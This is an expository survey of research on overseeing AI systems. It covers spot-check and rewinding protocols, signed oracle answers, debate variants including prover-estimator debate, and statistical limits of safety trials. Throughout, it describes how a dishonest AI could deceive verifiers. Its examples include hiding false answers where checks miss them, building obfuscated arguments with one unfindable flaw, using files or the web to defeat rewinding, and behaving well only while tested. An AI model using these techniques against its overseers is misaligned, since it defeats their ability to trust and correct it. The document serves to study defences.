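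*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) compares the computation behind this theorem to the search for a drug. Each row of a table is a possible molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and a 0 means that the molecule passed. Suppose there are 200 tests and 2²⁰⁰ molecules, and each result is a fair coin toss. The table then has about a 63% chance of containing at least one row of all zeros. The AI system claims that such a row exists. Anyone who knows which row it is can confirm the claim with 200 tests, but finding the row without that knowledge is practically impossible.

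A dishonest AI system can pick a molecule at random and behave as if that molecule had passed every test. A verifier who never tests the molecule sees what she would have seen if the claim were true, so she accepts the claim. To avoid this, she has to test the molecule herself, so the AI system has to tell her which one it is. Naming one of 2²⁰⁰ molecules takes 200 bits, and there are only 200 test results to check. The conversation therefore can't be much shorter than the list of results it was meant to replace.

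Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız use the same table to prove a result about secrecy. In general, no protocol can convince a business partner that the molecule exists without revealing enough to identify it, however long the partner checks.

Chen and colleagues give a simpler intuition for why succinct checking fails. If the output depends on all the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check each one.

Human judgments are more predictable than coin tosses. A lawyer's view of one memo is good evidence about her view of the next draft, and a protocol might use such regularities. But a dishonest AI system would put its false answers where the regularities break down, so the protocol needs regularities with no exceptions that the system could exploit. The known ways around the theorem either assume something much stricter than "similar documents get similar answers" or give the verifier some extra power.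 Debate, for example, adds a second AI system and assumes that one of the two is honest.

### Results that survive a few false answers

Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 customer complaints, predicts whether a certain engineer would say each one describes a safety defect, and computes a single output from its predictions. The engineer has time to judge only sixty of the complaints herself.

If the output is the parity of the answers (whether the number of defects is odd or even), one false answer flips it. Sixty random checks of the 10,000 answers have a 0.6% chance of including the false one. The parity of the complaints has no practical use, but one false answer can also make the report "no complaint describes a safety defect" wrong.

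Now suppose the output is whether at least half of the complaints describe a defect, and the true number is below 4,500. To produce a false "yes", the AI system must falsify more than 500 answers, which is over 5% of the answers. The probability that sixty random checks all miss the false answers is below 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the engineer catches the lie at least 95% of the time. Sixty checks would also be enough for ten million complaints if the lie still required falsifying more than 5% of the answers.

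She could instead ignore the AI system and judge a random sample of complaints, but she would need about 1,000 to distinguish 45% from 50% with similar reliability.

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Spot checks can then expose a wrong output, provided that the prover, here the AI system, fixes all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. In the most efficient version of their protocol, the prover sends a hash of all its questions and answers and uses Kilian's method to prove that some record with this hash leads to the claimed output. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle. With ε = 5%, the verifier checks 40 questions, and a prover that claims a wrong output passes with probability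 at most 13%. Repeating the protocol lowers this probability further.

Chen and colleagues also have a version that needs no cryptography and works even against provers with unlimited computing power. It saves about as many human judgments, but the verifier's computing time still grows with the number of answers. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the number of checks also grows with the number of stages.

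These protocols treat the oracle as a fixed function whose answers an honest prover knows exactly. Real reviewers are harder to predict. An honest AI system that predicts the engineer's judgment correctly 99% of the time would pass all sixty checks only 55% of the time, and at 95% accuracy it would pass them less than 5% of the time. The engineer would therefore have to tolerate some mismatches. Changing the output would then have to require many more false answers than ordinary disagreement produces.

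Shares, averages and large majorities are often robust, as long as the result isn't close to the threshold. For example, a company could use spot checks to confirm that its moderators would uphold most of the decisions an AI system made last year.

Searches for a single fault aren't robust. Chen and colleagues motivate their work with an AI system that writes a long legal contract, where a verifier must confirm that every passage is correct. If the contract has one bad clause, a single wrong answer about that clause changes the verdict, so the example does not meet the robustness assumption as it stands.

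Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, might make many tasks robust. This helps with honest mistakes, but it doesn't make the contract easier to check. Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses and five lawyers would judge each one. To hide one bad clause, the AI system has to falsify three of the 5,000 judgments. The overseer would need to check more than 3,100 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, whereas reading the contract once takes only 1,000 judgments. More lawyers per clause would not help, because the share of judgments the AI system must falsify stays at about one in 2,000. Chen and colleagues list a proper theory of redundancy as an open problem, but the argument about the ten million documents shows that no such theory can make searches of this kind robust in general.

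Step-by-step investigations can also be fragile. Suppose someone tracing a fault in a factory first asks whether it is electrical, then asks nineteen more questions that depend on the answer. If that first answer is false, she could end up at the wrong machine even if the other nineteen answers are true. The investigation is robust only if later questions would expose the early mistake.

### Oracles that answer at impossible points

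Chen and colleagues also show that if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a verifier can check any computation with a single oracle query, even the parity of 10,000 answers. The prover fits one polynomial, G, through the questions and another, F, through the answers, so that G(17) is the seventeenth question and F(17) is its answer. It commits to both and proves that these questions and answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks a random z, queries the oracle at G(z), and checks that the result equals F(z). If every answer is true, the two are equal for every z. If any answer is false, they are different polynomials in z and agree at very few points, so the check almost certainly fails.

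But the oracle has to answer at G(z), which is usually a point like (5,7) that corresponds to no actual question. A lawyer can't answer there, but a database can be extended to such points because any table of values extends to a low-degree polynomial, as the four documents did. Computing the value at a new point generally uses every entry, so someone the verifier trusts must hold and process the whole database. The keeper of a fixed archive could do this, but it would be much harder for the live web, which changes constantly and which nobody holds in full.

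Chen and colleagues see this result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn. If a model reproduced a reviewer's judgments exactly, an overseer could treat those judgments as an ordinary computation and would not need an oracle. Cases where the model and the reviewer differ are the difficulty, and a dishonest AI system would look for them.

### Rewinding the AI system

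An overseer can save an AI system's exact state and restore it later, which she can't do with a person. Guan and colleagues use this in place of the hash function. Suppose the AI system has worked out its 10,000 answers. The overseer saves its state, asks for answer 17, restores the saved state and asks for answer 4,203. The system has no trace of the first question when it receives the second, so it can't adapt one answer to the other. Its possible replies form one fixed table, just as the separated provers' replies amounted to one fixed split of the social network. Guan and colleagues prove that one rewindable prover can prove everything that several separated provers can.

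For robust computations, the protocol needs a number of oracle queries proportional to 1/ε and is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier reads the description of the computation once, in advance. After that, the time for each check depends mainly on 1/ε and the length of the input and output. The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation.

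They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, to measure how many oracle queries the verifier has to repeat. The oracle was a small classifier that is given only six of an image's nonzero pixels and identifies the right digit 59.4% of the time. Each computation ran the classifier on the same image many times, with six pixels chosen at random each time, and reported whether a majority of the outputs were a given digit. As the number of queries in the computation rose from 256 to about 67 million, the median number that the verifier had to repeat stayed between 74 and 80. At the largest size, that was one query in every 840,000. The probability that a false claim would pass was below one in a trillion.

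The verifier was faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million queries. At the largest size, it took an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. These ratios probably overstate the relative time the protocol would take in real oversight, because the classifier's answers came from a table prepared in advance. With a human reviewer, answering the queries would take far longer than everything else.

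The experiment measured how much work the protocol took with an honest prover, not whether an AI system could cheat. Guan and colleagues used the first 50 images that met a minimum level of robustness, and for the median image, around 30% of the answers had to be false to change the output. They acknowledge that for a simple majority like this one, the verifier could have done without a prover by sampling about as many answers herself. The protocol is more useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

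The guarantee also fails if the AI system has any storage that the overseer does not rewind. A file, a website or another AI system could hold a note about earlier questions. A clock could also be a problem, since the AI system could use it to vary its answers from one restoration to the next. A model that answers questions inside a sealed machine might have no such storage, but an agent that browses the web and writes to shared folders does, unless the overseer can rewind the websites and folders too.

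### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues remove the need to repeat queries by having the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A laboratory would sign "this molecule, this test, passed", and the AI system would collect 200 such statements. It would then give a short cryptographic proof that it holds signed answers to all the questions in the stated computation and that these answers lead to the claimed output. The partner would never contact the laboratory and would learn nothing about the molecule except that the claim is true.

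This covers every computation, even one whose result can change when a single judgment changes. Someone lying about a judgment would need a signed false answer, so the parity of 10,000 judgments is as easy to check as their majority.

However, signatures require the engineer to make all 10,000 judgments once. With spot checks, she makes only sixty if an AI system predicts her judgments well. Signatures save work only for people who would otherwise have repeated hers, so they do little for the lawyers with ten million documents. They are better suited to laboratory measurements and official records, which are expensive to produce and which many parties want to rely on. They also suit answers from another computer program, which trusted hardware can run and sign.

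Everyone also has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret. In the model, a question always gets the same answer, but a molecule may fail a real, noisy test one day and pass it the next. A dishonest AI system could therefore submit the molecule repeatedly and keep only the signed pass. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to refuse repeat submissions or sign a summary of all the results.

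### Whether the cryptography will hold

Signed answers and the most efficient protocol for robust computations both rely on hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. The one-query protocol relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that finding such inputs or solving the lattice problem is hard, and AI systems have recently started to produce results relevant to such assumptions.

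The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on/off variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The hypothesis is that the time needed for the worst cases grows at least as fast as cⁿ for some constant c greater than 1. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its internal models had refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic has also announced a refutation.

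OpenAI also published a version of its proof that Lean, a proof-checking program, had accepted. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that this version proves a slightly weaker bound on speed than the written paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are leading an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They have asked people not to treat their involvement as certification. As of the end of October 2026, no outside group had confirmed the result. A proof that Lean accepts is unlikely to contain a faulty step, so the reviewers' most important job may be to check that the formal statement means what OpenAI claims.

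A refutation would not break hash functions by itself. The claimed algorithm is faster than exponential but still slower than polynomial, and it leaves open whether P equals NP. Attacking a hash function through 3-SAT also requires writing the whole function as a formula. A circuit for SHA-256, a standard hash function, has more than 100,000 logic gates, and the formula needs about as many variables. As an illustration, an algorithm that took $2^{\sqrt{N}}$ steps on N variables would need about 2³¹⁶ steps for N = 100,000, while a simple search for two inputs with the same fingerprint takes about 2¹²⁸.

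The new results may have more direct consequences for elliptic curves, which many signature schemes and deployed proof systems use. Guan and colleagues cite a preprint that assumes these results and derives a subexponential algorithm for the problem underlying elliptic-curve cryptography. If that is correct, such systems will need larger keys or replacements. The signed-answer protocol requires only a secure hash function, so an overseer could use signatures that don't rely on elliptic curves.

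Guan and colleagues treat these developments as a reason to prefer protocols without cryptography. But rewinding replaces a mathematical assumption with one about isolation, which currently seems easier to break if the AI system has access to files or the web.

### Tasks that nobody can describe

All these protocols need a description of the computation. The verifier must know which questions to put to the oracle and how to combine the answers, even though she lacks the resources to carry out the whole computation herself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out tasks people don't know how to do, and list such tasks as an open problem.

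The gap is a little narrower than it sounds, because the description only has to include how to judge a result, not how to find one. People who don't know how to design a drug can still list the tests it should pass, and the AI system can search for a molecule by any method.

For many other tasks, people can write a description but can't tell whether it is the right one. A foundation choosing between two research programmes could have scientists answer 500 questions about each and fund the one with the higher average. A protocol could confirm that an AI system reported the averages correctly, but the averages might be poor predictors of which programme would achieve more.

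The contract has a similar problem. The procedure "ask a lawyer about each clause and accept if every answer is favourable" is precisely described, but it misses two clauses that are harmless separately and ruinous together. Asking about every pair of 1,000 clauses would take another 499,500 questions and would still miss problems that arise only from three clauses together.

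## Debate and arguments whose flaw no one can find

The lawyers with ten million documents would have a much easier job if a second AI system looked for the document that the first one missed, because a lawyer would have to read only the document it pointed to. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on this principle. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. After enough training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

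Debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first system had switched to Hawaii, it would have lost, because it would have left unchallenged the claim that Bali is better than Alaska. A debate follows a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments. The judge never sees the rest and relies on each debater to have picked its best reply at every point.

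### Why debate works with any oracle

As in a game of Hex, one system (the proponent) makes the "there is" choices and the other (the opponent) makes the "for every" choices. If only the proponent speaks, the judge can settle questions whose "yes" answers have a short certificate (the class NP). Each further turn may let her settle harder questions, and Irving and colleagues show that polynomially many turns are enough for every problem in PSPACE.

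Long computations can be turned into games of this kind. Suppose the proponent claims that a program with a small memory runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and then outputs "yes". The proponent states what the memory contained halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one half of the claimed run must contain an error, and the opponent picks a half that does. The two players repeat this on the chosen half, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

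If that step is a question to a lawyer about a document, the judge asks the lawyer the same question. She never needs an answer at a point like (5,7), so the argument works with any oracle. The argument assumes that one of the two debaters is honest, so the impossibility theorem for a single prover does not apply.

Debate can also settle questions that spot checks can't. Suppose the proponent says that exactly 612 of the engineer's 10,000 complaints describe a safety defect. It then says how many of these are in the first half of the pile, and the opponent picks the half whose count it disputes. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after 14 rounds, one complaint is left for the engineer to judge. Her single judgment tests the exact total, including whether it is odd or even. This works only if both systems can predict her judgments accurately.

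### Cross-examination and pointers

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates in which people played the two AI systems and argued about physics puzzles. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Dishonest debaters often made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them.

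The researchers responded by adding cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from the point when the opponent made a particular statement. The copy doesn't know what was said afterward, so a dishonest debater has to settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. In the human debates, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead of a copy.

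In theory, cross-examination can commit a debater to a table too long to write down. The proponent might claim to have a three-colouring of a map with 2ⁿ countries. Each copy of the proponent names the colour of one country, the opponent finds a border with the same colour on both sides, and the judge asks two copies about those two countries. The judge doesn't need the polynomials that separated provers use to expose the bad border, because the opponent finds it. This extends debate to NEXP, again with any oracle.

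Pointers extend debate further, to every problem in RE. A debater can use a pointer to mark an entry in a table of any finite size, and the judge can look at that entry and its neighbours without reading its address, which might be too long to read. The proponent can then claim that a program eventually stops and commit to a complete record of its run. If the program never stops, any finite record that shows it stopping must contain a wrong step, and the opponent can point to it.

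| Form of debate | Problems it can settle | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | PSPACE | An honest debater always finds a winning move if there is one, however long the search |
| With cross-examination | NEXP | The same, and the copies cannot communicate or see later rounds |
| With pointers | RE | The same, and the judge can look up any entry in a finite table of unlimited size |

In all three results, the debaters do the hard computation and may need unlimited computing power to do it. The results show that a judge's weakness need not limit what debate can settle, but they leave open whether any debater could do what its role requires.

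### What debate costs

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that an honest debater need little more computing power than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In their simplest protocol, the proponent writes out every step of a computation, the opponent picks one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, while the number of human judgments stays constant. A lawyer could confirm that all 1,000 clauses of a contract are acceptable by judging a single clause, as long as the opponent would recognise a bad one.

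People often disagree, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose an AI system reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one study as flawed. The system predicts that three-quarters of human raters would call the study flawed. If the opponent objects, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with the prediction.

The number of ratings this takes grows with K², where K measures how far small errors in all the predictions can shift the final result. In the worst case, K is about as large as T, and the protocol saves no work. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the one disputed step, which is far from practical, though a proof written to keep this number small could probably make it much lower.

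*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the input and the debate the judge has to read. To reduce this number, the proponent runs the judge's checking procedure and writes down the result of each elementary operation, or gate. The opponent names one gate. The judge then reads the gate's name, its claimed result and its two inputs, which comes to about $\log_2 m + 3$ bits for a procedure with m gates.

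They prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the program use a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input length.

For an input of a million bits, the judge must read at least 20 bits if the answer can depend on every bit of the input, because a judge who reads fewer, one after another, can reach fewer than a million different positions in the input. The number can be somewhat higher. If the procedure for checking an n-bit input has n² gates, or a trillion in this case, the formula gives about 43 bits. That is still a tiny part of the input, but the theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also counts bits rather than human judgments, and how many questions about human values a debate would need is still an open question.

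### Arguments with one hidden flaw

Doubly-efficient debate requires someone to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An AI system that has learned from vast amounts of data may immediately reach a conclusion that would take billions of such steps to justify. The obvious remedy is recursion, in which the proponent gives a short argument made of large claims, the opponent picks one, and the proponent breaks down only that one. If an argument has 1,000 claims and each breaks down into 1,000 smaller ones, the proponent has to write only 2,000 claims instead of a million.

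For this to work, the opponent has to know which claim to pick. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters in the physics debates could often prevent this by building arguments in which both debaters knew the conclusion was false but neither could tell which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

They also describe how to construct such an argument. A debater defending a false claim F chooses a statement A that neither debater can judge and that has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater then makes two claims, "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody knows which.

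The dishonest debater can then split each of these claims in the same way. To defend "A", it chooses another uncertain statement B and claims "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, both claims are true, and if A is false, exactly one of them is false. Splitting "A implies F" the same way brings the total to four claims, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

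Suppose an argument contains about 1,000 claims, one of which is false. A judge who checks one claim at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. The honest opponent can't direct her to it because it doesn't know which claim is false either. It can truthfully say only that one of them must be, and that each has about the same 0.1% chance.

Now suppose that an honest debater gives an argument of 1,000 true steps, and a dishonest opponent says that one of them must be false but that it can't tell which. The judge hears the same objection and again finds nothing wrong with the step she checks. Because the two cases look the same to her, she can't accept the true conclusions without also accepting false ones.

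Here the opponent can read all 1,024 claims and still not recognise the false one. In the case of the ten million documents, by contrast, an AI system that reads quickly can get through the whole archive and recognise the document with confidential advice.

Barnes and Christiano thought that, for every physics question they had studied, a dishonest debater could make an argument whose flaw no one could find. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so their evidence shows that the problem arises with real questions but not how often. The honest arguments weren't much easier to check. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to favour the honest side.

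They also give the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Standard tests show it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows one of these claims is wrong but can't say which without helping to factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause problems in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the test's proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so the other side's failure to find one is evidence that the proof is sound. A physicist has a harder time convincing a judge when their only reason is that, after years of solving similar problems, one approach feels cleaner than another.

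They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would be likely to find a flaw. This requires the argument to be short, or to stay valid unless many of its steps are wrong. Limiting the debaters' computing power can reduce the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, the class for which a prover can send one short proof to a verifier who may toss coins.

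### A second oracle for the machine's intuition

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving try to describe this difficulty mathematically. To their existing oracle for human judgment, they add one for the AI system's intuition. Either oracle may return "don't know". The machine's oracle gives the same answer as the human one wherever the human one has an answer, and it also answers some questions that people can't. Each of its answers can in principle be broken down into steps that a person could judge, though possibly a great many.

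This gives a dishonest proponent a new way to lie. It can claim that its intuition rules out a factor in a range of numbers, when its intuition actually leaves the question open. The opponent has the same intuition and can't prove otherwise.

Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that the opponent could test whether the proponent has the knowledge it claims. The opponent secretly multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of the proponent which ranges contain a factor of the product. If the copy answers wrongly, the opponent can use the factors to prove it. If the copy says it doesn't know, this should count against the proponent's claim about the original number. But they couldn't make this a sound rule, because nobody can say precisely when two problems are similar enough for a failure on one to count against a claim about the other.

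The opponent also can't always make a test problem with a hidden answer. Suppose the disputed claims are about whether any input to a hash function produces a particular rare kind of output. To set a test, the opponent would have to find such an input itself, which is just as hard for it as for the proponent.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent gives probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims. The opponent, called the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover can win points by showing that an estimate is wrong, but it has to say whether the estimate is too high or too low.

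1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes". The prover gets a small initial reward if a random draw with that probability agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim under discussion into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. The protocol draws a random set of answers from these probabilities and works out what they imply about the larger claim.
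4. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points. The estimator's score is always the reverse.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim. The stakes rise each round.
6. When the claim is small enough, a person judges it, and the protocol scores the estimator's last probability against that judgment.

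The argument with 1,024 claims shows why obfuscation no longer helps the prover. The prover claims F, which is false, and the estimator correctly assigns it a probability of zero. The prover then offers "A" and "A implies F". The estimator's answer is that exactly one of the two is false, with equal probability for each. This is consistent with its estimate for F, so the prover gains nothing. The prover picks A but can't tell whether the 50% estimate for it is too high or too low.

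After ten rounds, the estimator gives the last claim a probability of 1,023/1,024. If the prover objects that this is too low, it gains 1/1,024 of a point when the claim is true and loses 1,023/1,024 of a point when the claim is false. The claim is false in about one in 1,024 debates, so the gains and losses cancel out on average. The prover would gain points on average if it could recognise the false claim, but then an estimator with somewhat more computing power could have recognised it too and given better probabilities.

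The soundness theorem shows that, for any strategy the prover uses, some estimator can keep the prover's average score at or below a limit, apart from a small error. This limit is lower when the prover's answers are less accurate. The estimator needs at most a fixed multiple of the prover's compute, but that multiple grows quickly with q, the number of subclaims per round, because it contains the factor $2^{3q}$. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

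The proof shows that such an estimator exists but gives no practical way to build it. It starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely and corrects it wherever the prover could distinguish its probabilities from the truth. Each correction uses the correct answers, which nobody has. In practice, developers would have to hope that training produces an estimator about as good.

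Completeness means that an honest prover can secure a positive average score whatever the estimator does, provided the prover knows the correct answers to all the subclaims and its breakdown of the problem is stable. The estimator may lie for several rounds, but eventually it must either contradict its earlier probabilities or face a human judgment. Because the stakes rise each round, the prover then gains more than it has lost.

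### What stability rules out

A breakdown of a claim into subclaims is stable if small errors about the subclaims can cause only small errors about the claim. More precisely, it is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable breakdown.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Suppose there are 600 studies, of which 400 favour the drug. Overturning the majority means discrediting 100 of the 400. If someone picks those 100 at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and the majority is certain to be overturned. No other pattern of errors is more likely to overturn it for the same chance of error per study, so ρ is 4. The claim that all 600 studies are sound is much less stable. If someone makes one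 study unsound at random, each study has only a 1-in-600 chance of being wrong, but the claim is always false, so ρ is 600.

The honest argument with 1,000 steps is as unstable as the dishonest one. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is false and that each step has a 0.1% chance of being false. Its estimate is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 percentage points on each step, so the honest prover can gain very little. The protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones, so it rejects both. This is usually safer than accepting both, but people lose the use of true answers they can't confirm any other way.

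Every breakdown into q subclaims is at least q-stable, because the chance that at least one subclaim is wrong is at most q times the largest chance for any single subclaim. But when ρ = q, the protocol does only about as well as checking subclaims at random. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, random checks would need about 100,000 (10⁵) debates to catch one hidden flaw. If ρ were 4, about 1,000 (4⁵) debates would give a useful training signal.

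The honest prover needs only one stable breakdown, but for some problems every breakdown it can find efficiently may be unstable. The debate would then reject the right answer even if both systems knew it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better protocol could work without stability. They hope that the important problems fall into two groups. The first is mathematical arguments, which depend on every step but can be checked by a program such as Lean. The second is scientific conclusions, which usually rest on many imperfect pieces of evidence, none of them decisive, and so may well be stable.

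A long contract doesn't fit either group, because one bad clause can ruin it and no program can judge a clause. Doubly-efficient debate still works if the opponent can recognise the bad clause. Contracts are difficult when several harmless-looking clauses together cause damage and neither AI system can identify which ones.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability in a way that left an error in the main proof. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The theorem's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so even a well-trained system may give some wrong answers. An average guarantee is acceptable when people can notice and repair mistakes, but it gives little assurance about a single irreversible decision.

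### What a safety case still has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Marie Buhl and others published a sketch of one based on debate. It relies on a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, so a developer would have to show that the arguments used in training are stable. Nobody has shown this for any realistic task. The developer would also need evidence that training had produced debaters close to those in the theorems, because an opponent that makes no objection may not be good enough to find the flaw.

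The sketch also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they see. Collecting more judgments can average out random mistakes. But if judges are consistently wrong about some kind of claim, both debaters will learn to exploit the error, and the honest one may lose for giving the correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worry that debaters could hide information in the subclaims they choose. How accurately people judge debates is a question for experiments.

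A debate has to end with something the judge can examine. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is pointless if nobody reveals the coin. Two AI systems could debate the gene-drive mosquitoes and narrow their disagreement to how one species of fish would respond to having fewer larvae to eat. If no existing evidence settles that question, the judge can't decide it until someone runs a trial or releases the mosquitoes.

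## Trials and field records on actions with late or dangerous consequences

A trial could show how the fish respond to having fewer larvae to eat, if the response is common and fairly quick. Trials are much worse at ruling out rare disasters, and a short trial gives only indirect evidence about effects that take decades to appear.

### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. If this probability is 5% or less, a clean record would be surprising for a system that fails at rate p or higher, and statisticians say they have 95% confidence that the rate is below p. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

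$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. So it takes about 300 clean trials to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100. If one failure happens along the way, it takes about 4.7/p trials instead.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could pass the corresponding test for injuries in two months.

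This is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies during the test. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of confirming this would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. If the cars are only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is correct about small numbers but matters little here. The estimate it criticises, 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of confirming the 20% improvement, corresponds to about 43 deaths, enough for the bell curve to work reasonably well. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't use the bell curve.

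A larger fleet of 10,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in less than seven weeks. But if the cars were as deadly as human drivers, about three people would die on average over that distance. Any test that follows the 3/p rule produces three failures on average if the failure rate is p, because it runs 3/p trials. For cars this may be acceptable, since human drivers would have killed as many people over the same distance.

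Testing by trial is not acceptable if a failure would be a catastrophe. To show that an AI system causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in a million decisions, people would need to observe three million decisions without one. At one decision a day, that takes more than 8,000 years. If the true rate were one in a million, the test would cause three catastrophes on average.

A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. Suppose a company plans to let the system make N decisions and wants at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe. The failure rate must then be below 0.01/N. Showing that takes 300N clean trials, which is 300 times the number of decisions the company plans to use the system for.

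All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Discussing the RAND figures online in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas (2016) pointed out that test miles count only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. An AI system that can tell when people are testing it might behave well in all three million trials and cause a catastrophe in its first real decision. Even without deception, a software update can make the old version's record a poor guide to the new one.

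Other evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose engineers have good reasons to be 90% sure that a system's failure rate is practically zero, and think there is a 10% chance that it is p. Then 0.75/p clean trials bring the probability that the rate is p below 5%. This is a quarter of the usual number, but how far it can be trusted depends on the engineers' reasons, which someone has to check. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations, tests that concentrate on difficult situations, and pilot schemes under rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. They still expect some uncertainty to remain.

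### When an untrusted party can reduce the data needed

Even if an AI system has already run millions of trials, its report that they all went well can't shorten the verifier's test, because a dishonest system could send the same report. She still needs about 3/p trials of her own, unless an opponent can point her to a situation that triggers the failure.

But a prover can sometimes help with another difficulty in learning from data, which is that complicated rules take more examples to learn than simple ones. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) study a client who buys a predictive model from a company she doesn't trust. A cryptographic proof that the training program ran correctly wouldn't reveal bad data, so the client checks the model against fresh examples of her own. They call this PAC verification, after "probably approximately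 correct", the standard theory of learning from random examples.

Suppose a company sells a hospital a rule that uses a blood test to predict who has a disease, and the rule is wrong about 15% of patients. The hospital can measure this error rate with a few hundred patients. Finding out whether 15% is close to the best a rule of this kind can do is harder, because another one might be wrong about only 5%. The company has to prove that no rule of this kind does much better than its own.

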